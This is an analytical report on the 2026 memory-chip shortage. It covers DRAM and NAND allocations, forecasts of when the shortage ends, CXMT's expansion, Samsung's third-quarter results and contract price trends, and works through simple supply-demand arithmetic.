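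Whether memory is sold or only allocated makes little difference to a company that arrives late, because it can't get the memory either way, but it matters for a forecast. If contracts cover 65% of output and buyers with looser allocations give up a quarter of theirs, almost 9% of the year's output becomes available again (0.25 × 35%). If other customers are still waiting, they will take it immediately. If demand has weakened everywhere, it becomes a surplus, and in the hypothetical market described earlier, a surplus of just 5% cut the price by about 41%.

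### How much of their requests buyers received

DigiTimes's sources estimated that memory makers could usually supply only 60–70% of what a customer originally wanted. Micron said in March that it could meet about 50–66% of customers' demand in the medium term, according to MarketBeat (2026). Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* puts the figure at 60% for the whole industry, citing Nikkei Asia.

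A rate of 60–70% means customers asked for 1.4 to 1.7 times as much memory as the makers could supply. They may have needed less, since buyers exaggerate their orders in a shortage. Micron's estimate is better evidence of severe rationing than the two press reports because it comes from the company itself, but Micron can't know how much of its customers' demand was genuine.

Customers can also use less memory per server than they planned. In June, Micron raised its forecast for growth in the number of servers sold in 2026 from a low double-digit percentage to the high teens. It said this was possible because customers were putting somewhat less DRAM in each server than it had expected, to build as many servers as they could from a limited supply. A cloud company that receives 65% of the memory it requested may therefore be able to complete more than 65% of its servers, each with less memory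 than planned.

Buyers of NAND were slightly better off because they had more suppliers to choose from. Some outsiders expected supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 as new capacity opened and consumer demand stayed weak. People in the industry told DigiTimes that this was too optimistic, because companies would still want large numbers of SSDs for their data centres. Kim said on 30 July that Samsung was discussing multi-year NAND contracts with major customers. If those customers signed, less flash would be left for everyone else.

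### What remains for phones and PCs

Chen estimates that HBM and AI servers will take about 70% of DRAM. C.K. Chang, chief executive of Apacer, another Taiwanese module maker, estimates that servers were already taking about 60% of DRAM capacity in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (2026).

Suppose the world makes 100 units of DRAM in 2026 and servers take 60, leaving 40 for phones, PCs, cars, televisions and everything else. If output grows by 20% in 2027, a little more slowly than Micron expected it to grow in 2026, it reaches 120 units. If AI takes 70% of that, or 84 units, the rest of the market gets 36, which is 10% less than the year before. At that share, output would have to grow by a third, to 133 units, for the rest of the market to keep its 40 units.

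If a phone maker had enough DRAM in 2026 for 100 million phones with 8 GB each, 10% less DRAM would be enough for 90 million. It could still make 100 million by giving 20 million of them 4 GB instead of 8. But phones need more memory to run AI features on the device, so the company would be cutting memory when it wanted to add some.

The real cut could be larger, because Chang's 60% covers all servers, while Chen's 70% covers only HBM and AI servers. If ordinary servers took another 10% of output in 2027, only 24 units would remain for the rest, 40% fewer than in 2026. Chang and Chen may also have measured different things. 鲍 reports Chen's figure as a share of capacity, but Notebookcheck reports it as a share of output. The two shares differ considerably for HBM, which yields far fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM.

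The move away from phones and PCs had started before the August report. Micron's business for these devices shipped fewer bits in its quarter ending in late May than in the previous one, but higher prices raised its revenue by 49%. Phone and PC makers therefore paid more in total for less memory. DigiTimes's sources expected these makers' DRAM allocations to fall noticeably again in 2027.

The cuts would be uneven. Some of Micron's multi-year contracts are with makers of consumer devices, and nine of the 16 it had signed by June were with smaller companies in the car industry. A large phone maker with cash for a deposit can reserve its supply as a cloud company can. Smaller manufacturers, especially those that mostly sell cheap phones, have less to offer a memory maker and less room to raise their own prices.

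### Module makers at the end of the queue

Independent module makers such as Apacer and Adata are in an even weaker position. They buy memory from the large manufacturers and turn it into modules and SSDs for shops, industrial customers and smaller computer makers. On 24 July, Chang told investors that the big manufacturers might supply such companies with only 30% as much in 2027 as in 2026. His forecast covered only the supply to module makers, and the world's production of DRAM would continue to grow.

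A much smaller fall in the overall supply for consumer products could cause this. In the example, 40 units went to uses other than servers. Suppose module makers received 5 of these, and phone, PC and other device makers bought the other 35 directly. In 2027 there are 36 units. If the memory manufacturers serve their direct customers first and give them 34.5, module makers are left with 1.5 units, 70% less than before. The direct customers lose just over 1%. Module makers would lose less if direct customers had less priority, so Chang's forecast depends on how strictly the manufacturers put module makers last.

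Chang said Apacer's greatest risk was now failing to get chips, rather than paying too much for them as before. The company had increased its inventory to NT$12.4 billion ($383 million) by the end of June, 48% more than three months earlier. It was also arranging a five-year loan of up to NT$4 billion, partly to buy more chips whenever manufacturers offered them.

Much of that 48% may be higher prices rather than more memory. Samsung's average DRAM price rose by about 45% in the quarter. If Apacer's purchase prices rose by the same amount, the quantity it held could have grown by as little as 2% if it had replaced all its older chips, or by about a third if it had kept them and bought more. Apacer now holds expensive memory that would lose value quickly in a slump. Chang saw no sign of one, and expected severe shortages to last until at least the middle of 2027.

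## The dispute in July and August over when the shortage will end

In July and August 2026, analysts and executives predicted end dates for the shortage ranging from late 2027 to after 2030, but they defined its end differently. Some meant when new fabs open, others when supply catches up with demand, and others when prices fall, which can happen early if buyers stop stockpiling. So a forecaster who expected smaller price rises in 2026 could agree with one who expected scarcity until 2029.

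### Dates later than 2028

On 3 August, Isaiah Williams called Samsung's forecast "rather optimistic" in TechRadar's *Samsung's latest report suggests the RAM crisis is only just getting started*. He cited a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which he had found through GamesBeat's *RAMageddon*. Deloitte expected Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to raise their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027. It did not expect this spending to produce new supply until 2029 or 2030, because a memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production.

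The forecast of new supply in 2029 or 2030 is compatible with that of Samsung's Kim Jaejune, who had said that the shortage would persist through 2028 and that it was hard to predict what would happen beyond 2029. Williams's criticism applies more to the headlines that had shortened Kim's forecast to "until 2028".

Deloitte's date is also weaker evidence than the firm's name might suggest, because it comes from a Business Today article by Nidhi Singal, published on 6 July. Deloitte did, however, interview experts about how long new capacity takes to add. It says shortages and high prices "may persist until 2029 or even 2030" if demand for memory from the largest cloud companies stays as high. In the same report, Deloitte expects an unsettled market for two to four years, which from July 2026 means until between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

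The later date makes most sense for fabs that companies are only now deciding to build. But Micron was already building in Idaho, and SK hynix in Yongin. SK hynix had brought forward the first cleanroom at Yongin from May to February 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027*.

Chey, the SK Group chairman, had spoken of 2030 in March, but in July he talked mainly about 2027 to reporters at a business forum. He said customers had asked SK hynix for 60–100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026. Because AI accounted for more than half of all chip consumption, he estimated that total demand would grow by 50–60% or more. He added that no company had meaningful new capacity coming in 2027.

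His minimum of 50–60% looks too high. If AI takes 55% of memory and demand from everyone else stays flat, total demand grows by 33–55%. Reaching his minimum requires either the upper end of the customers' requests or a much larger share for AI. Customers may also be inflating their requests, as they usually do in a shortage.

Some forecasters had predicted a late end to the shortage well before the summer. In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a February report for the research firm Gartner, Masters (2026) expected DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030 but NAND supply only through 2027.

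The longest forecast came from Simon Chen, the Adata chairman who also confirmed the DigiTimes report about 2027 output. Udinmwen (2026), in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*, reports that he thinks the shortage could last another decade. However, HotHardware quotes Chen telling a Taiwanese newspaper that after 2030, people could discuss "whether the AI bubble will occur in 2040 or 2050". The quote is a machine translation, and it reads more like a joke about people who predict a bubble than a forecast of memory supply.

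### 2028 as the turning point

MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, argued on 5 August that the shortage would last until 2028. Several companies were building at once, and he expected 2028 to be the earliest year in which all their projects would add to output (Benzinga, *The Memory Bottleneck Is Set To Persist Until 2028, Expert Says*, 2026).

Hwang (2026) had been slightly more hopeful in March. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, he called 2028 the likely turning point and contrasted it with other analysts' talk of 2030. By August, he considered 2028 the earliest possible date. According to PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*, he forecast that the main makers would produce 26% more DRAM in 2026 but thought the extra volume would not be meaningful before the second half of 2027.

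Hwang's reasoning is as consistent with a glut as with a recovery. High prices encourage every maker to build, and if all the new fabs open in the same year or two, supply can exceed demand. He told Benzinga that the "ultimate risk" was a fall in AI investment. The people who predicted a glut mostly agreed with him about the fabs but disagreed about how soon the new capacity would outgrow demand.

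### Earlier relief and the risk of a glut

Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) in May that the AI boom looked like earlier memory booms, only bigger. On 21 July, the DigiTimes article *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors wondered whether record spending on AI data centres could lead to too much DRAM.

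The investment research firm Bernstein put numbers on the fall. Brecher (2026), in *DRAM crisis*, reported them on 8 July. (The DRAM price for 2026 follows from Bernstein's forecast of a 43.2% rise in 2027.)

| Average price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, per gigabit | $1.56 | $2.23 | $1.05 |
| NAND, per gigabyte | $0.30 | $0.32 | $0.10 |

These averages imply that DRAM prices will either start falling during 2027 or collapse in the first months of 2028, and neither fits a shortage that lasts through 2028. If DRAM began 2028 at $2.23 and fell by the same amount each month, it would have to end the year below zero to average $1.05. Even so, Bernstein's forecast price for 2028 is about twice what DRAM cost before the shortage.

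Shuli Ren of Bloomberg expected the turn at about the same time. King of Computer Media's *Bloomberg dampens outlook* (2026) summarises her argument that the shortage had already peaked in the second quarter of 2026. She expected supply to match demand in the last quarter of 2027 and possibly exceed it in 2028, because projects that companies had planned earlier would start producing just as the first rush of AI construction slowed. The same article reports that the bank UBS expected no relief before mid-2028. (Its details need care, since it values Micron's long-term contracts at $10 billion, a tenth of the real figure.)

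In May, Kyung Kye-hyun, who used to run Samsung's chip division and still advises the company, had suggested a similar date. PC Gamer's *Former Samsung boss predicts the memory crisis could be over* attributes the expected relief to a surge in Chinese production. Kyung's own words, as quoted by SamMobile (2026), are more cautious than either site's summary. He saw "a possibility that the market will change" in the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028, when supply surges. He also said demand might weaken after 2028 if large technology companies earned too little from their AI investments.

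Morningstar expected relief to come late. Im thought that price rises would taper but that DRAM prices would stay strong into 2028. Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO* forecasts rapid growth in capacity from the second half of 2027 and falling prices from 2029. The 2029 date is later than Bernstein's and close to what Kim's forecast implies.

The NAND shortage was the most likely to ease first. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026), published two days before Samsung's call, forecast that DRAM would become even tighter in 2027 but that NAND prices would come under pressure in the second half of that year. NAND makers were adding capacity and stacking more layers of memory cells on each chip, while high prices were putting people off buying phones and PCs. Strong orders for data-centre SSDs would not offset this unless a new technology created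 much more demand. The shortage could therefore end for SSD buyers a year or more before it ends for RAM buyers.

### How much memory CXMT could add

CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.55 billion) in a July share sale, which gave it much more money for new fabs. Counterpoint Research (2026) expected CXMT's capacity to grow from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 by 2027, to double by 2030 and to triple by 2035.

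The increase to 420,000 is a 31% rise. CXMT made about 9% of the world's DRAM, measured in bits, so 31% more output would add roughly 3% to world supply. Demand growth of 20% a year would absorb that in less than two months. Counterpoint expected CXMT's share of bits to reach only about 11% by 2028, because its rivals would also be growing.

An extra 3% of supply from CXMT could do little to end a severe shortage, but it could make prices fall much further once the market was close to balance. In the hypothetical market described earlier, a 3% surplus lowers the price by 27%. Hwang similarly told Benzinga that Chinese capacity alone was unlikely to break the cycle soon.

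CXMT also had no reason to sell cheaply while memory was scarce. Morningstar forecast that the company's operating margin would jump from 14% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, which is inconsistent with a price war.

Larger estimates of Chinese supply mostly concern later years. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* cites a Reuters report that CXMT's existing and planned fabs could together process more than 600,000 wafers a month. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, estimated that CXMT's capacity would reach about 950,000 a month by 2030. The 30% in the headline is the share that Dan Niles, an investor, thought China as a whole could reach, not a CXMT target. He pointed out that Japan had taken most of the DRAM market from American companies between 1975 and 1985, and South Korea had later displaced Japan.

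Other Chinese companies could add to this. According to Citrini's research, reported by Tom's Hardware, the government was pressing CXMT to share its technology with three of them. One, Swaysure, had finished a building in Shenzhen with room for 140,000 wafers a month. Another, JHICC, had cleanroom space for 120,000 and expected to receive equipment for the first half of it by the end of 2026. At full capacity, the two sites would add more wafers than CXMT's own expansion to 2027, but the companies can't reach that output until they have the machines and know how to run them.

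CXMT is limited mainly by its equipment, because export controls prevent it from buying advanced tools such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It can print fine patterns with older machines by going over the same layer several times, but this costs more and creates more chances for error. Morningstar estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind the leaders and would struggle to catch up beyond its next generation of DRAM.

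The gap already shows in CXMT's output. Morningstar estimated that by the end of 2026 CXMT would have about a sixth as many wafers as the three big makers combined, or a seventh of the four companies' total. But it expected CXMT to make only 10% of the world's DRAM bits that year. Each CXMT wafer therefore seems to yield about two-thirds as much memory as a rival's, even though the rivals use many of their wafers for HBM.

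CXMT also needs thousands of experienced engineers for its new fabs, and even the older lithography machines are in short supply. Some US lawmakers wanted to tighten the export controls or forbid American companies to buy Chinese memory. A ban on purchases would probably affect world supply less than a ban on equipment, which would prevent CXMT from making the extra memory at all. CXMT made 97% of its sales in greater China in 2025, and a Chinese phone maker that buys from CXMT leaves more of Samsung's memory for other buyers.

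### How small differences in growth move the date

Even for 2026, analysts disagreed about how fast supply was growing. Hwang's 26% was well above the roughly 20% that Micron had forecast, while Borecraft's *Korea's HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test* cites an IDC estimate of about 16%. TweakTown cites unnamed analysts who thought production had to grow by 12% a year through 2027 to meet demand but would grow by only about 7.5%. The 7.5% figure may refer to wafers or capacity rather than bits. If it refers to bits, it is far below the other estimates.

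A simple model with invented numbers shows how much such differences matter. Suppose makers produce 100 units of DRAM in 2026 and buyers want 110. Supply grows by 20% in 2027 and faster from 2028, when the new fabs open. Unmet demand does not carry over from one year to the next.

| Demand growth per year | Supply growth per year from 2028 | Demand in 2028 | Supply in 2028 | First year without a shortage |
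|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 158 | 156 | 2029 |
| 15% | 30% | 145 | 156 | 2028 |
| 25% | 30% | 172 | 156 | 2031 |
| 20% | 25% | 158 | 150 | 2030 |
| 20% | 35% | 158 | 162 | 2028 |

If demand grows five percentage points more slowly, the estimated end of the shortage moves from 2029 to 2028. If it grows five points faster, the end moves to 2031. The same change in supply growth moves the end by a year in either direction. Nobody could forecast AI demand two years ahead to within five points, so nobody in August 2026 could say with confidence when the shortage would end.

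An extra 3% of supply from China would turn the small shortage of 2028 in the first row into a small surplus. If demand grew by 25%, there would still be shortages in 2028 and 2029 even with that supply. People probably disagree so much about CXMT because its output could end the shortage if the market is nearly balanced, but would matter little if demand keeps growing quickly.

Real markets also adjust through prices, which the model leaves out. A shortage of 16 units would raise prices until some buyers gave up. In a surplus, some makers would leave new cleanrooms empty, as Samsung has said it might.

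### AI budgets and memory per task

How fast demand grows depends mostly on how much cloud companies spend. Deloitte expected the largest ones to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026, over twice what they had planned in January. About 30% of their data-centre investment would go on memory that year and 36% in 2027.

Chey's and Bernstein's forecasts for 2027 are hard to reconcile without another huge increase in cloud companies' budgets. If the companies bought 60% more memory, the low end of what Chey said customers had requested, and paid 43% more for it, as Bernstein expected, their memory bill would rise to 2.3 times the 2026 level (1.6 × 1.43). Even if they spent 36% of their budgets on memory instead of 30%, those budgets would have to grow by about 90%. They could, since they grew very fast in 2026. Otherwise, cloud companies will have to buy less memory than they requested, or prices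 will have to rise less than Bernstein expected.

Some of the demand was also temporary. TrendForce found that DRAM buyers were purchasing early to protect themselves, which widened the gap between supply and demand. When they stop, the shortage could end sooner even if AI spending holds up.

More efficient AI could have a similar effect, but Deloitte's report and Hwang's interview focus on investment and factories and omit it. In the model, suppose that growth in AI work alone would raise memory demand by 25% a year, but better software cuts the memory needed for each task by 5% a year. Demand then grows by just under 19% a year, and the shortage ends in 2028 instead of 2031. However, people could use AI more as it gets cheaper, which could cancel much of the memory saving. The rate of efficiency gains is perhaps the least certain of the main assumptions, because software can change within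 months, much faster than fabs can.

### Who gains when buyers expect scarcity

Memory makers and module sellers both benefit when customers expect a long shortage. Peter Shu, chairman of the Taiwanese module maker Transcend, said the shortage could run into 2028. Borecraft's *Transcend chair says memory shortage runs into 2028* notes that heads of module companies tend to make such remarks when supply is tight. Shu's forecast may well be right, but his and Simon Chen's add little to the manufacturers' own statements.

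Forecasters who expect the shortage to end sooner have interests too. Michael Burry, an American investor, disclosed in early July that he had bet on a fall in Micron's shares, according to King of Computer Media. He would profit if expectations of a glut pushed the shares down. Computer makers want suppliers to believe that prices will soon fall.

Kyung's warning deserves more weight because an adviser to Samsung has little to gain by telling its customers that they might benefit from waiting. Chey's position is more mixed. He stressed the shortage and called for more fabs, but he also described memory prices as "abnormal" and said they had to fall, or the market would shrink and new competitors would enter it.

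Contracts and spending on fabs are better evidence than interviews because they commit money. The deposits and minimum prices in the multi-year contracts suggest that large customers did not expect a glut in 2028. The makers' spending shows that they expect to sell the output of their new fabs, but it also brings the end of the shortage closer. If all three makers increase spending as much as Deloitte forecast, they may together build too much capacity even if each is right about demand.

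Samsung seems to have worried about this itself. Earlier in 2026, Gizmodo cited a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, based on unnamed industry sources, that Samsung was limiting its expansion partly because the market might weaken in 2028. If that was true, the public evidence doesn't show whether Samsung had become more confident by July or was counting on the whole industry to limit expansion and keep supply short.

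### The price-fixing precedent

In September, Jason Chen, chairman of the PC maker Acer, went further and accused suppliers of using public forecasts to coordinate. According to *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing* (Duprey, 2026), Chen argued that antitrust law stops them from agreeing on prices directly, so they signal to one another by predicting a shortage until 2030. Such signals could work without a secret meeting, because a maker that believes its rivals expect scarcity and won't cut prices has less reason to cut its own.

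Acer buys a lot of memory, so its chairman is not neutral, and he offered no evidence of an agreement. He also weakened his argument by including Adata among the companies sending signals, because Adata has no fab output to hold back.

People take the accusation seriously partly because memory makers have fixed prices before. The US Department of Justice began investigating in 2002, after computer makers including Dell complained about DRAM prices, and uncovered a conspiracy that had run from 1998 to 2002. Samsung pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $300 million fine. Hynix, now SK hynix, paid $185 million and the German company Infineon $160 million. A Micron sales manager pleaded guilty to obstructing the investigation. In 2010, the European Commission fined nine companies a total of more than €331 million over the same cartel and gave Micron immunity for revealing it.

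Later accusations have not succeeded. In 2018, after DRAM prices had nearly tripled in about 18 months, a law firm brought a class action against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The court dismissed it, and in March 2022 an appeals court agreed that the buyers had not made a plausible case for a conspiracy. High prices and similar decisions by three companies don't prove an agreement, because each may have responded to the same market in the same way.

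Marc Garciaguirre filed a new class action in a federal court in northern California on 25 June 2026. He alleges that the same three companies fixed DRAM prices again and used a coordinated move to HBM as cover for reducing the supply of older DDR3 and DDR4 memory. All three had shifted production to HBM, but demand from AI customers gave each of them a reason to do so independently.

Samsung's decision not to cut back HBM in 2026, even after ordinary DRAM had become more profitable, might help the plaintiff. But Samsung had ordinary commercial reasons for it, since it expected better HBM prices in 2027 and wanted to keep Nvidia, a large customer. To win, Garciaguirre will need evidence that the companies acted together.

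## From late August to December 2026: higher profits and a repeated forecast

Samsung broke its own records again in the third quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won on revenue of 195.3 trillion, and the chip division earned 106.5 trillion of the profit, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026). When it published these results on 29 October, the company repeated its forecast that memory would be scarce in 2028. Memory prices were still rising, but far more slowly than in the spring, and by the end of November several forecasters expected them to fall in 2028.

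| Trillions of won | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | 171.5 | 195.3 | +14% |
| Company operating profit | 89.5 | 107.4 | +20% |
| Chip division revenue | 127.5 | 147.1 | +15% |
| Chip division operating profit | 89.2 | 106.5 | +19% |
| Phones, televisions and appliances, operating profit | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| Capital spending | 16.8 | 29.0 | +73% |

The company's profit was almost nine times that of a year earlier and beat the market forecast of 105.7 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). But revenue was 7% below the 211 trillion won that analysts had predicted after the July call. The exchange rate probably explains most of this shortfall, because memory sells mainly in dollars and the dollar had weakened against the won. Samsung estimated that currency movements took about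 10 trillion won off its operating profit compared with the second quarter, according to 黄's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026). Without them, profit would have risen by 31% instead of 20%.

Kim Jaejune, the memory executive, told analysts that Samsung's average DRAM price had risen 20% and its average NAND price almost 10%. In early July, TrendForce had forecast rises of 13–18% for ordinary DRAM and 10–15% for NAND (DRAMeXchange, *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026). That forecast was roughly right, though TrendForce had badly underestimated price rises the previous winter. Samsung shipped only a few per cent more bits than in the spring, so most of the growth again came from prices.

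Memory revenue was 140.7 trillion won. *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* (고, 2026) cites estimates that memory made a profit of around 110 trillion won and that chip design and contract manufacturing together lost about 1.5 trillion. With that loss, memory's profit would have to be about 108 trillion to match the division's total, a margin of 77%. Im had estimated a margin of 71% for the second quarter, when Samsung also set aside half a year's bonuses.

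### Capital spending and payments to shareholders

Samsung expected to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, about 60% more than in 2025, including 76.8 trillion won in chips. The memory spending was for new fabs and other infrastructure for AI, and most of the contract manufacturing spending was for the site in Taylor, Texas.

According to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026), Samsung had also started building an HBM plant at Onyang, south of Seoul, about a year ahead of plan, and aimed to open it in June 2028. Onyang is a packaging site, so the plant will probably stack dies from other fabs and produce no wafers itself.

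Samsung will pay its shareholders even more than it will spend on the fabs. On 21 August, its *Expected Amount and Implementation Plan for 2026 Shareholder Returns* (2026) announced payments of 90–110 trillion won for the year. A policy set in January 2024 commits the company to returning half of its free cash flow from 2024 to 2026, and it paid out 29.3 trillion won in the first two years. The announcement implies free cash flow of roughly 240–280 trillion won over the three years, nearly all of it from 2026.

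On 29 October, the board approved a first instalment of 30 trillion won, or 4,601 won a share. After this and other payments already made or planned, 55–75 trillion won remained. The board will decide in late January 2027 how to divide the remainder between dividends and share buybacks.

Samsung leaves customers' advance payments under multi-year contracts out of its calculation of shareholder returns because the payments are "in the nature of deposits". If it included them, it would pay half of the money to shareholders while still owing it to customers. The exclusion also confirms that the cash flow behind the shareholder returns comes from selling memory.

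Samsung can pay out this much, so it is not short of money for new fabs. Construction time and its own caution about a glut limit how fast it can expand. Fortune's *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit as AI chip demand surges* (2026) reports that South Korea's central bank had warned that the economy was becoming too dependent on chips.

### HBM for 2027 and the second group of contracts

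Samsung had sold all the HBM it planned to make in 2027 at its target prices, and customers kept asking for more, 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. This was a recovery from mid-2025, when Samsung was still struggling to get its HBM through Nvidia's tests. Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled in the third quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue. Its share of the HBM market had risen from 21% in the first quarter to 33% in the second, according to Counterpoint figures that 张 cites. Samsung believed this share had reached about 38% by the third quarter, matching its share of all DRAM.

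In April, Samsung had expected HBM to become nearly as profitable as ordinary DRAM once buyers negotiated prices for 2027. It did not disclose the new prices, but TrendForce expected HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A bit of HBM uses about as much wafer area as three bits of ordinary DRAM, so even at $5.50, HBM would bring in only as much revenue per wafer as ordinary DRAM at $1.83. That is slightly below the $1.90 average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, and HBM also has the extra cost of stacking.

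Samsung still planned to more than double its HBM4 and HBM4E shipments in 2027. It had little reason to do so for short-term profit, but Nvidia and other large customers need HBM for every AI processor they sell.

Samsung now had multi-year memory contracts with ten large customers, up from five in July, when it had been close to signing five more. It was negotiating with another ten, and some of those talks were almost finished. The customers had also become more varied and included companies in the phone, car and network equipment industries. That gives Samsung a little more protection if AI spending falls, because those buyers would not all want to leave their contracts at once.

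According to 권, Samsung's target of placing 60–70% of its capacity under contract refers to its capacity in 2030. If capacity grew by half by then, for example, 65% of it would equal almost all of Samsung's present output. The target therefore commits Samsung to far more memory than the same percentage of its 2026 capacity would, but it doesn't show how much of the 2027 output customers have to buy.

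### Samsung's October case for a shortage in 2028

In July, Kim had based his forecast for 2028 on customers' requests and the lead time of a fab. In October, 권 reports, Samsung attributed it to the combined opinions of "various market research firms", which it did not name. Counterpoint and Gartner had published such forecasts, so Samsung fairly described one side of the debate. But these public reports are weaker evidence than Samsung's own order book, because only Samsung knows what its customers have requested.

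Samsung may have cited outsiders for legal reasons. It faced a new class action over DRAM prices, and in September the chairman of Acer had accused memory makers of coordinating through public forecasts, so repeating other people's predictions was safer than making its own. It's also possible that Samsung was less sure about 2028 than about 2027, for which it still gave its own forecast.

Samsung did offer two arguments about supply. It said the memory industry would invest much more in 2027, but that this would hardly increase the number of bits produced in 2028, because it takes time to build a fab and begin processing wafers in it. This is right about new fabs, but output in 2028 depends more on what companies spent in 2025 and 2026, and Samsung's own investment in chips rose by more than 60% in 2026. Machines bought in early 2027 for a finished cleanroom could also produce some memory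 by 2028.

Samsung also argued that HBM4E and HBM5 would take more factory capacity per bit, because they have larger dies and more metal layers (the levels of wiring above the transistors). For each layer, the fab deposits material, prints a pattern, etches it and polishes the surface flat. A wafer with more layers occupies the machines for longer, so a fab with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month.

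In the earlier example, HBM took three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so 100 TB of HBM used 100 wafers that could have made 300 TB of ordinary DRAM. If the ratio rises to four, the same 100 TB of HBM uses 133 wafers, which could have made 400 TB. The supply for phones and PCs would shrink further even if HBM purchases stayed the same.

This argument is better than the one about investment because it applies to fabs that are already running. The size of the effect is uncertain because Samsung gave no figure for the new ratio, and higher yields could offset part of the loss.

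### SK hynix, Micron and Dell on 2028 to 2030

SK hynix forecast a longer shortage than Samsung did. Its third-quarter press release, published in late October, predicted that the shortage would "persist through 2030", according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'*. In March, by the more reliable account, the chairman of its parent group had said only that the shortage could last until 2030. The company expected self-driving cars and robots to add to demand for memory after 2030.

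SK hynix was meanwhile speeding up construction that could end the shortage. 张 reports that the company planned to finish all four fabs at Yongin by 2033 instead of 2045, and to spend about 54 trillion won on the second Yongin fab and a new one at Cheongju. If SK hynix started both at the end of 2026 and needed three and a half years, they would produce their first wafers in mid-2030. That fits its forecast, but the plan would also add a lot of capacity just as the predicted shortage was due to end.

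Micron invested more than $25 billion in its 2026 financial year, compared with the about $20 billion it had planned in December 2025. It intended to spend substantially more in the 2027 financial year, mostly on HBM and other DRAM, with construction alone costing at least $10 billion more than the year before. Micron's managers said in November that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. They also said customers wanted more memory over the next five years than the company could promise.

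The chief executive of Dell, which buys memory for its PCs and servers, also warned that the crisis could last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*. A buyer normally gains from persuading its suppliers that prices will soon fall, so his warning is more notable than one from a memory maker. But Dell resells the memory inside its computers, and customers who fear higher prices order sooner. Dell was also reportedly among the companies stockpiling memory in February.

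### Contract prices in the fourth quarter and in 2027

The table shows TrendForce's figures for quarterly changes in contract prices. The figures for the last quarter of 2026 come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), those for DRAM in 2027 from EconoTimes, and those for NAND in 2027 from 권's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026). All are forecasts except the first figure for DRAM.

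| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | +55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 0 to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | Falling for all products |
| Q3 2027 | 0 to +5% | No figure |
| Q4 2027 | 0 to +5% | No figure |

Counterpoint expected much the same for DRAM, with smaller increases in early 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of the year.

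DRAM will still cost much more on average in 2027 than in 2026, because it was much cheaper at the start of 2026 than at the end. If a price of $100 in the first quarter of 2026 rises by the midpoint of each of TrendForce's ranges, it reaches $209 in the fourth quarter and averages $164 for the year. If the price then stays at $209 throughout 2027, the average for 2027 is 27% higher than for 2026.

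The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that ordinary DRAM would be 32% more expensive in 2027 than in 2026. By this reckoning, the average 2027 price would need to be only about 4% above the price at the end of 2026. TrendForce's quarterly figures imply a rise of about 45%, close to the 43% that Bernstein forecast in July.

The outlook for NAND changed more. In July, TrendForce had expected prices to come under pressure in the second half of 2027. On 25 November, it said they would start falling in the first quarter of that year. It forecast NAND revenue of $419.3 billion in 2027, up 29%, and output growth of 25–30%. If makers sell everything they produce, the average price per bit in 2027 will be about the same as in 2026. But NAND prices more than doubled between the first and last quarters of 2026, so the 2027 average would have to be nearly a quarter below the price at the end of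 2026. That is much steeper than the fall of up to 5% forecast for the first quarter of 2027.

### Why some buyers cut their orders

Chinese cloud companies were the first to order less. Early in the fourth quarter, some began reducing their planned purchases of server DRAM for 2027, apart from what their multi-year contracts required. By mid-quarter, they were also cutting orders for data-centre SSDs. They couldn't get enough AI processors and already had large stocks, according to 권.

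North American cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM that the Chinese companies had given up, but not all of the NAND. This is good evidence that the DRAM shortage was real, at least in the autumn of 2026. If most of the unfilled orders had been exaggerated, the North American companies would have had little use for the extra supply. The Chinese companies cut only what they had not committed to buy, which suggests that multi-year contracts were working as intended, although falling prices had not yet tested them.

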